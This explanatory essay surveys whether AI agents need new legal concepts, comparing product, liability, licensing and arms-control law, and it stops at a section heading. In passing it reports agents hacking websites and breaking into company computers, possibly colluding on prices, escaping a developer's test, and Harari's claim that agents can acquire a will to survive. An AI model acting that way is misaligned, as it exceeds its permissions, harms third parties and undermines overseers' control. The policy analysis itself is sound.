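# Whether AI systems that act on their own need new rules, and what competing powers could agree on

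## What is being asked for, and the older rules it is contrasted with

An AI agent is a computer program that works towards a goal by taking one action after another, such as searching the web, writing files, sending messages or making payments, while a person checks on it only occasionally. Scholars, officials and public writers in many countries now want special rules that settle in advance what such programs may do and who is responsible for what they do. They want these rules both within countries and between countries that compete to build the most capable systems. They argue that most technology law was developed for things that do nothing until somebody uses them. An agent can take a step that its user did not choose and its developer did not foresee. The historian Yuval Noah Harari draws this contrast for general readers by calling AI an agent rather than a tool.

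The people who make this demand have little else in common. On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the machine-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to track their failures, according to Observer's *Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton Call for A.I. Safeguards* (2026). Gabriel, Keeling and two colleagues argued in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (2025) that people need to know who is responsible for agents and what happens when one makes a mistake. All four work at Google, which builds agents. Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, told a Moscow forum that the state and business should together set the limits of agents' authority and responsibility, though Inc. Russia points out that he gave no timetable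 and did not say how developers and users would divide the responsibility. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, opened a programme of voluntary standards for agents in February 2026, according to Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*.

### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are the orders that set when a military force may use violence, against whom, and how much, and which decisions it must first refer to a higher command. Commanders cannot be with every patrol, so they issue these rules to narrow in advance the decisions that soldiers have to make on the spot, such as at a checkpoint.

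Applied to AI, the phrase means rules on what an AI system may do, on whose authority and within what limits, and on how people and states respond when it exceeds those limits. The phrase isn't tied to one school of thought, and many who want such rules never use it. Gabriel and colleagues offer a simple rule as a starting point: an agent should do nothing that would be illegal for its human user to do. They acknowledge that this leaves a gap, because the law sometimes doesn't cover a situation. For example, an anxious user may describe symptoms to an assistant and get back something close to a diagnosis.

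Armed forces already face the question of how to respond when a system misbehaves. *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* (Kahn, 2023) argued that states have no established procedure for an accident involving an autonomous system, because with older weapons people made the life-and-death decisions, on site or at least in real time. Kahn proposed a framework that would give the states involved a way to de-escalate before such an accident became a conflict.

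The military comparison does not hold for punishment. Soldiers know they can face a court martial for ignoring the rules, but a program cannot be court-martialled. Rules of engagement for AI therefore have to bind the people and institutions around it: the provider (the company that develops an AI model or system and makes it available), the deployer (the person or organisation that puts the system to work), and the states with authority over both. Engineers can also write some limits into the software, such as a permission setting that blocks payments above a certain sum.

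### Generality and agency

A general-purpose AI system can do many kinds of task, including tasks its developer did not specify. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, attribute this breadth to how developers train the underlying model. The developer of a task-specific system, such as one that scores loan applicants, starts from the task and trains the system on past cases with known outcomes. The developer of a general-purpose language model instead hides random words in a very large body of text and trains the model to fill the gaps. The model develops an internal representation of language that it can also use to translate, code or draft contracts, even if nobody trained it separately for any of these tasks.

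An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools, with limited human oversight. Gabriel and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a better mobile phone contract. The agent fetches offers from a comparison site, picks one, authorises the switch, cancels the old contract and arranges payment of the cancellation fee from the user's bank account. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* states that EU law does not define the term and that people use it colloquially for different kinds of thing.

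Researchers have had to rely on working tests of what counts as an AI agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 widely used products. To be included, a product had to be able to do most of a task without the user, make at least three tool calls in a row unprompted, change things on a computer as well as read them, and cope with loosely worded instructions. The index uses words such as "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computation and attributes no intention or consciousness to the software. The case for new rules does not depend on the software having either.

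The contrast is with passive technology, whose effects depend on a person deciding how and when to use it. An assistant that drafts an email is passive because somebody has to read the draft and send it. An agent that manages a calendar can accept invitations and move meetings while its owner is offline. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a legal commentary on the policy for agents that China's internet regulator issued in May 2026, distinguishes models that produce wrong statements from agents that take wrong actions. The boundary of passive technology is not sharp, because a landmine or a thermostat also works with nobody at the controls. But each does one thing, which its maker fixed beforehand, in a place that a person picked.

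Generality and agency do not always go together. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates four systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy (how far the system runs without direction), efficacy (how much it can change its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter), goal complexity and generality.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
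|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Waymo's car has agency but little generality, since it can cross a city by itself but do nothing else. ChatGPT-3.5 had generality but little agency. It could translate, advise and write code, but it could not even send an email by itself. The ratings are two researchers' rough guides, based on their own judgement, and all four systems are now old, but the ratings still help show what is new. In *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, Toner, Bansemer and colleagues observe that AI systems which pursue goals are an old idea, but that progress in language models made developers think sophisticated general-purpose ones were within reach.

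The length of the tasks agents finish is one measure of what they can do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest comparing the number of steps a system can carry out reliably with the effort a person typically needs for the same work. Staufer and colleagues report that by 2025 agents had begun to write scientific papers that passed academic peer review, but warn that such reports are prone to conflicts of interest and hype.

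### Four kinds of older rule

Product-safety law places its duties on the maker, before the product reaches a buyer. The maker declares the product's intended purpose, tests the product against that purpose, and puts it on sale if it passes. The European Union's AI Act borrows this method. The method assumes that the product stays the same after testing and that people use it in only a few ways, as is true of a toaster.

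Task-specific AI fits the older rules well enough. Wang and colleagues give three reasons: the evaluator knows what the system is supposed to do, can define the range of inputs it will receive, and can expect a second evaluator to get the same result. A general-purpose model has no single task to test against, so evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning instead, and a good score on those is weak evidence that the model will do any particular job well.

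Agents make this harder because a series of decisions may cause trouble even when no single answer looks defective. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business in its office. Over a month, the agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and once offered to deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer and red tie. The *Wall Street Journal* later tried an improved version in its newsroom, where the agent lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. The sums were trivial, and the improved version did much better in Anthropic's office, so some of these failures may be due to immature technology. Still, it is hard to say which test before sale would have caught them.

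A second body of law holds the user liable, on the assumption that a person chose the act, such as firing a gun or posting a libel. Staufer and colleagues note that chatbots often do harm in this way, through a human who acts on their output, for instance by running malicious code that a model wrote. An agent, however, can break into a website directly.

Milder cases are harder for the law to handle. Gabriel and colleagues imagine a lawyer who tells an AI assistant to circulate a brief for feedback, and the assistant sends it beyond the intended in-house team. Nobody chose the resulting breach of privacy, but existing law can still apply. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports lawyers at a Congressional Internet Caucus event listing what a negligence claim generally requires: a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury that the law recognises, and a causal link between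 the failure and the injury. None of these requires that anyone wanted the harm. Criminal law generally does require a particular state of mind, which is much harder to find when the software acted unasked. Even in negligence, someone has to identify the missing precaution and who should have taken it.

Licensing regulates the operator. The state examines drivers, pilots and surgeons, and can revoke their licences, on the assumption that a competent human is in charge whenever the machine is running. That assumption fails for highly automated cars. The Society of Automotive Engineers grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, a scale that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt for AI agents. Up to Level 2 the driver must stay engaged, and at Level 3 the driver must be ready to take over. At Level 4 the car needs no driver under stated conditions, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere. Examining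 the driver therefore makes sense only up to Level 3. Above that, the person in the car is a passenger, and an authority that wants assurance has to examine the vehicle or the company that runs it.

The same point applies more directly to office agents, because using one takes no special skill. Staufer and colleagues included only products that a person with no software engineering expertise can start. According to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, the cyber-security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand also warned in May 2026 that governance designed for human actors may not carry over well to autonomous agents.

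Export and arms controls deal with physical objects, such as missiles, centrifuges and shipments of uranium, that inspectors can count and customs officers can stop at a border. Verification, which means checking that the other parties to an agreement are keeping it, has largely relied on this. An AI model is a file, and the political scientist Ian Bremmer wrote for GZERO Media (2023) that AI algorithms are much easier and cheaper to copy, share or steal than physical assets. He added that middling models already ran on computers anyone could rent for a few dollars an hour.

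A further difficulty is that AI is both a general-purpose technology and an immediate national security risk, so a control on the dangerous use tends to catch the profitable one as well. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, point out that nuclear energy was never a broad general-purpose technology, and that electricity, which was one, created no immediate national security risk. The contrast with arms control can be overstated, however. Bremmer conceded that the most powerful models still needed sophisticated hardware, and chips and data centres can be counted like any other equipment. *Responsible Adoption of General-Purpose AI*, the record of a seminar held by the Pacific Economic Cooperation Council in September 2024, includes a policy idea for tracing such hardware and checking the identity of customers who rent large amounts of it.

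### The competitors

Each of these older rules also needs an authority that can enforce it, and no authority has power over everyone who matters in AI. This condition is called multipolar competition, meaning rivalry among several states and companies, none of which can impose rules on all the others. The United States and China are the leading states. Kerry and colleagues contrast China with the G7 countries and their allies, and count India and Brazil among the middle powers with ambitions of their own. The European Union's influence comes mainly from its laws, which also apply to foreign firms that sell there. Smaller states often decline to pick a side. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations, for example, takes part in American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at once so that no single power dominates, according to the Bennett School's *Plural Pragmatism* (2026).

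The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and the Chinese ones include DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) describes OpenAI and its competitors as already in a fierce race for market share in agents. Many of the other firms that sell agents are also their customers, since nearly all of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined depend on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models.

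"Multipolar" seems a fair description even though the United States leads in AI investment. Estimates that Kerry and colleagues cited in early 2025 put the American total at $763 billion, against $97 billion for China and $46 billion for France and Germany together. That lead does not let Washington write rules for Beijing, and it may not last. Kerry and colleagues took DeepSeek's success in building on open models as a sign that the balance could shift. In Bremmer's account, governments also do not fully control the companies on their own soil. He called the arrangement "technopolar" because the firms that control the technology in effect set the rules for it.

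There are three broad views on how to govern AI systems that act on their own. The new-concepts view is that these systems need legal concepts that older technology law lacks, because that law deals with persons and the things persons use, and an agent fits neither description well. The adaptation view is that existing law can govern them with limited changes, because every agent has a provider and a deployer whom courts and regulators know how to reach. The competition-first view is that a country should not bind its own developers in ways that let rivals overtake it, even if the rules would be sensible if everyone followed them.

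## The case that systems that act need new legal concepts

Supporters of new legal concepts make two arguments, often without distinguishing them. The argument from agency is that AI agents take steps that no person chose. The argument from generality is that nobody can list in advance what a general-purpose system will do. A system may have only one of these properties, so each argument must be justified separately.

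### The argument from agency

Yuval Noah Harari has brought this argument to the largest audience, and its core has hardly changed since 2023. At a festival in London that September, he called AI the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself. Atom bombs could not, he said, and a human decided to bomb Hiroshima, according to Taylor's *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat* (2023). In *Artificial Intelligence*, a post about his 2024 book *Nexus*, Harari contrasted AI with Gutenberg's printing press, which could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that a person decides whether to use a knife to cut salad or commit murder, but AI is a knife that can decide by itself, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026).

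Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Technology law assumes that a person decides what a tool does, and it makes that person responsible.
2. AI agents settle some of what they do without a person, so some harmful acts follow from nobody's decision.
3. For those acts, existing law gives no answer, or a wrong one, about who is responsible.
4. Lawmakers therefore need concepts made for things that act.

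Harari spends most of his effort on step 2 and sometimes claims more than it requires. For example, he told the Davos audience that AI agents can acquire a will to survive, but a calendar program can send the wrong invitation without wanting anything.

Harari gives less support for step 3. His main legal example is personhood, the status that lets a company own property and sue. Rivers in New Zealand and certain gods in India have it too, but human executives or trustees make the decisions for all of them. Harari warned that an AI system with the same status could run a company and manage its bank account with no human making the decisions. If the United States allowed this, every other country would have to choose whether to let such companies in. That is a good reason for a legislature to think hard before it grants personhood to software, but it does not show that the law fails while software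 lacks that status. The remedies Harari proposed in 2023 were also fairly conventional, and a legislature could enact all three without creating a new kind of legal entity: deny bots freedom of speech, stop them from posing as humans, and tax large AI investments to pay for regulation.

Noam Kolt, who teaches law and computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, supplies most of what Harari leaves out. In *Governing AI Agents*, he describes agents as "not mere tools, but actors". To show what an open-ended goal leaves unspecified, he borrows an example from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user doesn't specify which platform to use, what to sell, which customers to target, how to market to them, whether the agent may pass work to other agents, or when it has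 to check with the user. The agent has to fill these gaps, and its choices may hurt people who never agreed to anything.

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a shareholder, delegates work to an agent, such as a manager, who has different aims and is hard to monitor. The common law of agency is a separate body of rules for the same relationship, and covers people who act on another's behalf, such as company directors and solicitors. (An "agent" in this legal sense is a person, so calling software an "agent" doesn't show that these rules apply to it.) Kolt uses both the economic theory and the law to identify four problems that AI agents raise.

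- **Information.** A user can't easily tell beforehand whether a general assistant is able to do a specialised job, or afterwards whether it did the job well and honestly. A human agent must tell the principal any fact that the agent knows, or should know, the principal would want. Nobody can yet say reliably what an AI agent "knows", so the duty is hard to transfer.
- **Authority.** A human agent must follow lawful instructions, stay within the authority given, and read vague instructions in the way the principal would reasonably want. Sometimes the agent must go back and ask. Kolt suggests that engineers could train AI agents to stay uncertain about their user's goals, which would make them more likely to ask.
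- **Loyalty.** A human agent owes the principal a duty to act in the principal's interest. For AI agents, the difficulty is to make sure that they act in the best interests of their users and seek consent where they should.
- **Delegation.** An agent may hand part of the job to another agent, human or artificial, and somebody has to settle when it may do so.

Kolt then argues that the usual remedies for these problems may not work on software. A bonus may not change how a program pursues its goal. Fines and disgrace don't deter it, and a supervisor can't keep up with a system that works very fast and sometimes takes steps no human would expect. He concludes that governments and companies need new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents serve more people than just their users, let outsiders see how agents operate, and divide liability among those who design, run and use them.

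This supports step 3 better than Harari does, but three objections limit it. One is that American law currently rejects the analogy. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard summary of the subject, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, though it qualifies this with "at present". Kolt accepts this and uses agency law only as a way to analyze the problem.

Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar whom Kolt quotes, raises a deeper objection. A principal is generally not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority. The victim can at least sue a human assistant who exceeds that authority, but cannot sue software. Agency law would therefore release the user from liability in the cases that worry people most.

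The third objection is that *Governing AI Agents* and similar proposals draw on the common law and leave out civil-law, religious and customary legal systems, as *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) points out. This matters because China, France and Saudi Arabia would also have to accept the rules.

Eliza Mik, who reviewed Kolt's article for the law journal Jotwell in November 2025, doubts the distinction between tools and actors. AI agents are software, she writes, and software has always failed to do what its users told it. If actors need a different legal regime from tools, someone has to say when a tool becomes an actor, and whether autonomy is a matter of degree. Kolt mentions a possible answer from the legal scholars Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who treat agency as a spectrum and would apply more of agency law as autonomy grows. That seems the most workable reply, but it gives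 up the sharp line that made Harari's version striking. It also makes the concepts look less new, because disclosure, authority and delegation are centuries old and Kolt is proposing to apply them to AI agents, which cannot be sued.

### The argument from generality

Jennifer Wang, Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Suresh Venkatasubramanian reach a similar conclusion without relying on autonomy. They ask which regulatory tools stop working when an AI system is not built for a particular task.

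1. Over the past decade, policymakers developed their tools for AI systems that do one task.
2. Those tools work because the developer, the buyer and the regulator all know what the task is.
3. A general-purpose system has no single task.
4. The tools therefore lose much of their force on such systems, and policymakers need others.

The evidence for the last step consists of four differences, each of which weakens a different tool.

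A single law for all AI works less well when the systems it covers are general-purpose. Programs that score job applicants, borrowers and tenants all aid decisions about people, so they raise the same worries about bias and explanation, and one set of rules can cover them. Colorado's 2024 AI law takes this approach. A language model can do that work too, but it can also write children's stories, draft contracts and produce computer code, and the risks of these uses have little in common. The uses share only the model's technical properties, such as its size and the computing power used to train it, which are easy to measure but a poor guide to harm. Covering all AI in one law also leads to drafting errors. New Mexico's HB 60 defines AI broadly enough to include systems that generate content, yet it requires disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output, which a lender can list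 for a credit score but nobody can list for a chatbot's paragraph.

Wang and colleagues add that the model keeps changing after the test, which makes testing before release less reliable even when the task is defined. Other companies retrain the model on their own data or give it their own instructions, and it can then behave quite differently on what looks like the same job. Wang and colleagues criticise California's SB 1047 on this ground. The bill, which the governor vetoed, would have made developers assess before release whether a model was reasonably capable of causing critical harm. The criticism is persuasive for harms that depend on setting, such as bad advice to patients, but weaker for a capability that would be dangerous almost anywhere, such as the ability to help make a biological weapon.

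The specialist regulator is also less useful than before. Experts in discrimination and due process could handle most task-specific systems, but general-purpose systems have also led to lawsuits over copyright and libel, frauds using cloned voices, and fears about chemical and nuclear weapons. Each field has its own doctrines and experts, and Wang and colleagues warn against combining them in one AI framework. This favours the adaptation view, since it depends on copyright lawyers and weapons inspectors already knowing much of what they need.

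Liability, the last tool, is hard to apply when many companies work on the finished system. The developer of a hiring program usually works with the employer and knows what could go wrong. The developer of a general-purpose model often can't foresee what a customer's customer will do with it, and courts seldom hold people liable for what they could not foresee. Telephone makers, for example, are not liable for crimes that people plan by phone. Under American product law, the supplier of a part is liable if the part itself was defective or if the supplier took a substantial role in fitting it into the product. That rule works for a brake pad, which remains the same part once it is in the car. But a company that retrains a model changes the model itself, and a court would have to work out, at great expense, whose change led to the harm.

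Wang and colleagues do not call for new legal concepts. They mainly recommend that regulators govern the uses and effects of AI and leave the models mostly alone. A lending rule would then apply to any system that decides on loans, whatever technology it uses. So the argument from generality, on its own, supports new tools and better drafting.

The argument becomes stronger when the system is also an agent. A use-based rule depends on identifying the system's use, and Suleyman's instruction involves several at once. To earn the million dollars, the agent might write advertisements, advise customers, handle their data and borrow money, all within one task and without telling anyone beforehand.

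### Subjects and objects

Lawyers have an older way to state the difficulty. Most legal systems divide the world into subjects, which hold rights and duties, and objects, which hold neither. The division goes back to Roman law, and every jurisdiction that has ruled on the matter has classed AI as an object, according to Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*

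When an object causes harm, courts look for a person or organization to hold responsible. Under product liability law, they look to the manufacturer. If the object is an animal, they may hold the owner strictly liable, meaning liable even without fault. If they find no one responsible, they call the event an act of God. Courts have occasionally named objects as defendants, as in *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), but only to settle the claims of owners who were absent or unknown.

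The method works best when the subject controls the object and can predict it. An agent fits poorly as an object because its user may not control or predict its individual steps, and poorly as a subject because it has no rights or duties and no money of its own to pay damages. Some scholars say this has already produced a "responsibility gap", a mismatch between where the law places responsibility and where people think it belongs.

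The size of the gap depends on the area of law. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* overstates it for tort law, the law of civil wrongs, by claiming that tort traditionally requires a clear causal link between human intent and the harm. Neither negligence nor strict liability requires such intent. The paper makes a better point about consumer law, where statutes make sellers disclose terms on the assumption that a human buyer will read them and think before paying. When an AI agent does the shopping, the seller can fully comply with the statute without anyone reading the terms.

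Alexander and colleagues write that today's hard cases on liability and copyright may be manageable while AI remains an object. They worry mainly about whether the law will stay coherent as systems become more independent and more like people. Owners may want to marry a companion robot or leave it an inheritance, which no one can do with an object, and countries may respond in conflicting ways. This is a forecast, and it gives a legislature little reason to create a new legal status now.

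*Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) makes the boldest version of the claim, that autonomous AI is moving entirely outside the distinction between legal and illegal. In Veitch's example, a company that copies novels from the internet as training data acts either legally or illegally, and a court can decide which, because the company is a legal person. But he argues that what the trained system later works out and does by itself is neither legal nor illegal. Because the system is not a legal person and no sanction can influence it, he considers applying legal norms to it a category mistake.

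But a dog is not a legal person either, and courts readily decide who must pay for a bite. Veitch needs a case in which no legal person is responsible for the object, and his best candidate is an agent that runs on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain jointly with no central operator. Such a program could hold its own funds and keep running after its creator has lost control of it. Even then, a court could hold whoever launched it liable. But the court might never find that person, and might have no one it could order to switch the program off. A new legal category would do little to solve this serious enforcement problem.

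### Classes in between

Several scholars have proposed categories between tool and person. In *Beyond Tools and Persons*, Ning and Ding (2026) suggest grading each robot or AI agent on four dimensions: how independently it processes information, how it acts in the physical world, how far it takes part in human relationships, and how well it sets goals and plans. The grades place each system in one of three tiers.

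| Tier | Examples | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Confined actors | Robot arms, diagnostic AI | Stricter product liability and safety certification |
| Socially aware interactors | Companion robots, AI tutors | Duties of care, transparency, and limited "operational rights" |
| Fully integrated agents | Future systems with long-term goals of their own | A qualified legal personhood, similar to a company's |

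Because a system may change after sale, Ning and Ding would have it graded again after major updates or long use, which improves on a single test before release. The weakness of their grading is that it gives priority to the social dimension. That suits a robot that an elderly patient has grown attached to, but a coding agent that can break into other companies' computers may have no body and no relationships, so its scores would put it in the lowest tier with the robot arm. The middle tier would also protect systems against "arbitrary deactivation", which is an awkward right to grant to something that a person may need to stop quickly.

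Ning and Ding describe another proposal, by Novelli, under which an AI system could be a "legal actor" that bears duties without being a person with rights. A related idea is "law-following AI", which *Towards Agentic AI Governance* summarises as agents designed to refuse illegal acts even when their principals order them. Alexander and colleagues distinguish two kinds of legal person that such debates tend to confuse. The law creates a company as a person and can abolish it, whereas it only recognises a human being as the person they already are. A proposal to give software a company's kind of status, to help settle liability, is much more modest than a proposal to give it a human being's.

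The standard objection to any kind of AI personhood is that it would let people avoid responsibility. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, whom Ning and Ding cite, call this "responsibility laundering", in which a firm assigns its riskiest work to an artificial person with no assets and then directs victims' claims to it. The legislatures of Idaho and Utah have declared that AI is not a legal person.

Giving agents duties without rights avoids some of that danger, but the penalty for a breach would still have to fall on the provider or the deployer. Law-following AI makes good sense as a requirement that providers build agents that refuse illegal instructions. This would be a demanding design standard of a familiar kind, and the law could still treat the agent as an object.

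### Landmines, guard dogs and trading programs

Even if Harari is right that AI differs in kind from the printing press and the atom bomb, it doesn't follow that the law lacks the concepts to deal with it. A landmine explodes without anyone deciding at that moment to set it off. A guard dog bites an intruder while its owner is asleep. A trading program buys and sells shares faster than its operator can read the prices.

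Lawmakers have already made rules for mines, dangerous animals and trading programs. Members of the 1997 Ottawa Convention may not use anti-personnel mines. Owners of dangerous animals must pay for injuries the animals cause, often without proof of fault. Financial regulators hold trading firms responsible for the orders their programs place, and European rules require firms to test the programs and to be able to cancel every outstanding order at once. Lawmakers looked at who laid the mine, kept the dog or switched on the program, and on what terms, so they did not need to find a human decision behind the particular explosion, bite or trade. Every AI agent has a provider and usually a deployer, and a court can examine their actions in the same way.

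The best reply is that these older things act alone but can each do only a few things. A mine can only explode. A dog can bite, chase or knock somebody over. A trading program can place and cancel orders on an exchange that can halt trading. Whoever keeps or uses one therefore knows what sort of harm to prevent, and can put up a fence or set a trading limit.

It is much harder to say what precautions a user should take when the instruction is to make a million dollars. The agent might mislead customers or break a platform's terms. Kolt warns that agents working for rival sellers may learn to collude on prices. He also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that people often leave something they care about out of the goal they give a system, and that the system may then push the missing thing to an extreme. In this example, the user left out honesty. Price-fixing and deceptive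 advertising fall under different branches of law and call for different precautions, and the user had no particular reason to think of either.

This difference is real, and the landmine comparison doesn't remove it, but it is less clear how much law it upsets. Liability for negligence generally requires that someone could have foreseen the kind of harm, not each step that led to it. Kolt cites studies from 2024 onwards in which agents hacked websites without help, and in 2026 agents broke into real companies' computers. A provider can now hardly claim that a break-in was unforeseeable. As more kinds of failure become public, fewer will count as unforeseeable, although the first victim of each new kind may still go uncompensated.

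Deployers can also limit in advance which tools an agent can use and how much it can spend. But Kolt notes that a principal who controls an agent tightly loses much of the benefit of delegating. For example, an agent that must ask before every purchase saves its user little work.

Together, these points support changing what legal duties depend on. A duty based on a product's intended purpose makes little sense when the user supplies the purpose later, in one vague sentence. Duties could depend instead on how much authority someone gave the agent, which tools it could reach, and whether anyone could stop it. These would be new concepts in technology law, though most are familiar in employment law. They also come in degrees, which partly answers Mik's question about when a tool becomes an actor. None of them requires a new legal category between persons and things.

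### New concepts without stricter rules

People who consider AI radically new do not necessarily want to restrict it more. In *AI Is Not A Product*, the policy writer Anton Leicht accepts much of the case from agency and generality, and concludes that regulators should worry less about what individual systems do.

Leicht begins with the trade-off between a model's benefits and its harms. The general knowledge that makes a model a good tutor for children also makes it useful to a criminal, and no one can easily remove one ability and keep the other. Product law has no way to weigh the benefits against the harms. A company that loses a lawsuit over one injury gets no credit for the thousands of people its system helped. Each interest group sees the harm in its own field and asks for a rule against it, but few people lobby for the benefits because they are spread across society.

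Leicht's argument about autonomy resembles Kolt's. Product law divides blame between a developer who advertises a use and a user who follows or ignores the instructions. Leicht expects that division to fail as agents serve many users at once, receive vague goals or act outside anyone's control. He goes too far when he adds that more autonomy leaves less responsibility to assign to anyone else, because a dog is highly autonomous and its owner still pays for the harm it does. His point about strict liability, which he takes from the policy analyst Dean Ball, is better. Making developers pay for every harm encourages safer design only if they can reduce the harm. If they can't predict what the system will do, they may not release it.

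Leicht also argues that product rules miss harms that build up across many products. If smartphones damaged teenagers' mental health, no single phone or app did it, and a regulator who inspected each one before launch would have found little wrong. Product rules also don't cover a model that a developer uses only internally, and they don't restrain a firm so desperate to win a race that it will break the rules and accept the penalty.

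He would instead regulate the companies that build the most capable models, and the data and computing power they depend on. He favours transparency requirements, some private oversight, and more work on keeping AI systems under control. In exchange, he would accept some scams, lost jobs and crimes that become easier to commit. These are serious harms, and they would fall mainly on people who had no say in the decision.

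Leicht and Wang et al. both start from the fact that a general-purpose system has no fixed use. Leicht concludes that regulators should focus on developers and computing power, while Wang et al. want them to keep focusing on uses and effects. Wang et al. would allow rules based on technical measures only where use-based rules are impractical, the danger is severe and plausible and comes from the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harm. They cite European rules on genetically modified crops, which targeted one laboratory technique. Seed companies instead used chemicals and radiation to produce random mutations, a method that may be just as risky, and the rules did not cover the resulting crops. A limit on computing power could fail in the same way if developers learn to train dangerous models with less of it.

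Neither regulating how AI is used nor regulating its developers covers every case. If a bank's agent turns down borrowers because of their race, regulators can enforce lending law against the bank no matter who built the model or how. If an agent breaks out of a test on its developer's own computers, there is no customer or downstream use to regulate, so regulators can act only against the developer.

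## The case that existing law can be adapted

Lawyers argued over the same question when the internet was new. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), the American federal judge Frank Easterbrook compared courses on internet law to a course on the law of horses. Courts have decided many cases about horse sales, racing, veterinary care and people kicked by horses. A student who studied only those cases would miss the general rules of contract, property and tort that decide them. Easterbrook advised getting the general rules right and then applying them to computer networks.

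Lawrence Lessig, then a professor at Harvard, replied in *The Law of the Horse: What Cyberlaw Might Teach* (1999). He argued that law is only one of four things that constrain people, along with social norms, prices and what he called architecture, the way a place or a system is built. A child who tries to buy pornography in a shop can't easily hide being a child, but on the early internet the seller had no way to tell. The rule against selling to children had not changed, but it relied on sellers being able to recognize a child, and the design of the network prevented that.

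For AI agents, Easterbrook would ask what a court couldn't decide about an agent's harm using general rules, and Lessig would ask which facts those rules rely on, such as a human buyer who reads the terms, have disappeared. Maarten Herbosch, who teaches law and AI at KU Leuven in Belgium, thinks lawyers have leaned too far towards Lessig since then and now tend to assume that a new technology needs new law. In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), he tests that assumption on American tort law and concludes that AI agents require repairs to the law rather than a replacement.

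### A warehouse fire

Suppose a company lets an AI agent run the ventilation at a chemical warehouse to save electricity. One night, without being told to, the agent switches off a fan it should have left on, and the resulting fire destroys a neighbour's building. The neighbour wants compensation.

The obvious claim is negligence. Herbosch argues that a court should judge the company's decision to put an agent in charge of ventilation, since the company did not itself decide to stop the fan. The court would ask whether the agent was suitable for the job and whether the company supervised it with reasonable care. If nobody could check the agent's individual steps, more would depend on whether the company should have installed it and kept using it. It would be enough that the company could have foreseen a fire.

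American courts often explain reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand. In 1947 he decided whether a barge owner was at fault for leaving the barge unattended in New York harbour, where it broke loose and sank. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Failing to take the precaution is negligent when B is less than P × L.

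Suppose an independent cut-off, which restarts the fan whatever the agent does, would cost the warehouse company $200,000 a year. Without it, there is a 2% chance each year of a fire that does $20 million of damage. The expected loss is 0.02 × $20 million, or $400,000 a year, twice the cost of the cut-off. A company that leaves it out is therefore negligent. This assumes the cut-off would prevent every such fire. If it only reduced the chance from 2% to 1.5%, it would save an average of $100,000 a year, and the company could reasonably leave it out.

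The formula also protects companies from impossible demands. Every AI system makes some errors, and as Herbosch points out, each further gain in accuracy tends to cost more than the last. Once another round of training would cost more than the accidents it would prevent, a developer can stop without being careless.

Courts can apply Hand's formula without proving what anybody intended, which makes it well suited to software. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two law professors at Yale, apply the same idea more widely in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024). When liability depends on a state of mind, a company might escape it by letting a program do the harm. Ayres and Balkin propose judging AI by objective standards that the law already uses elsewhere. A court can presume that an actor intends the foreseeable results of its actions, require reasonable care, or impose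 strict liability. The people and organisations that build and use the program would have to meet the standard.

For example, an American politician who sues a newspaper for libel has to prove that it knew the story was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. The rule exists so that fear of lawsuits does not silence journalists, but a chatbot has no such fear. Ayres and Balkin would treat a chatbot's libel like an injury from a badly designed product, and ask whether the companies behind it had done enough to reduce the risk. This approach suits civil claims but is harder to use for serious crimes, because the human who went to prison may not have intended the crime.

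### When nobody can estimate the 2%

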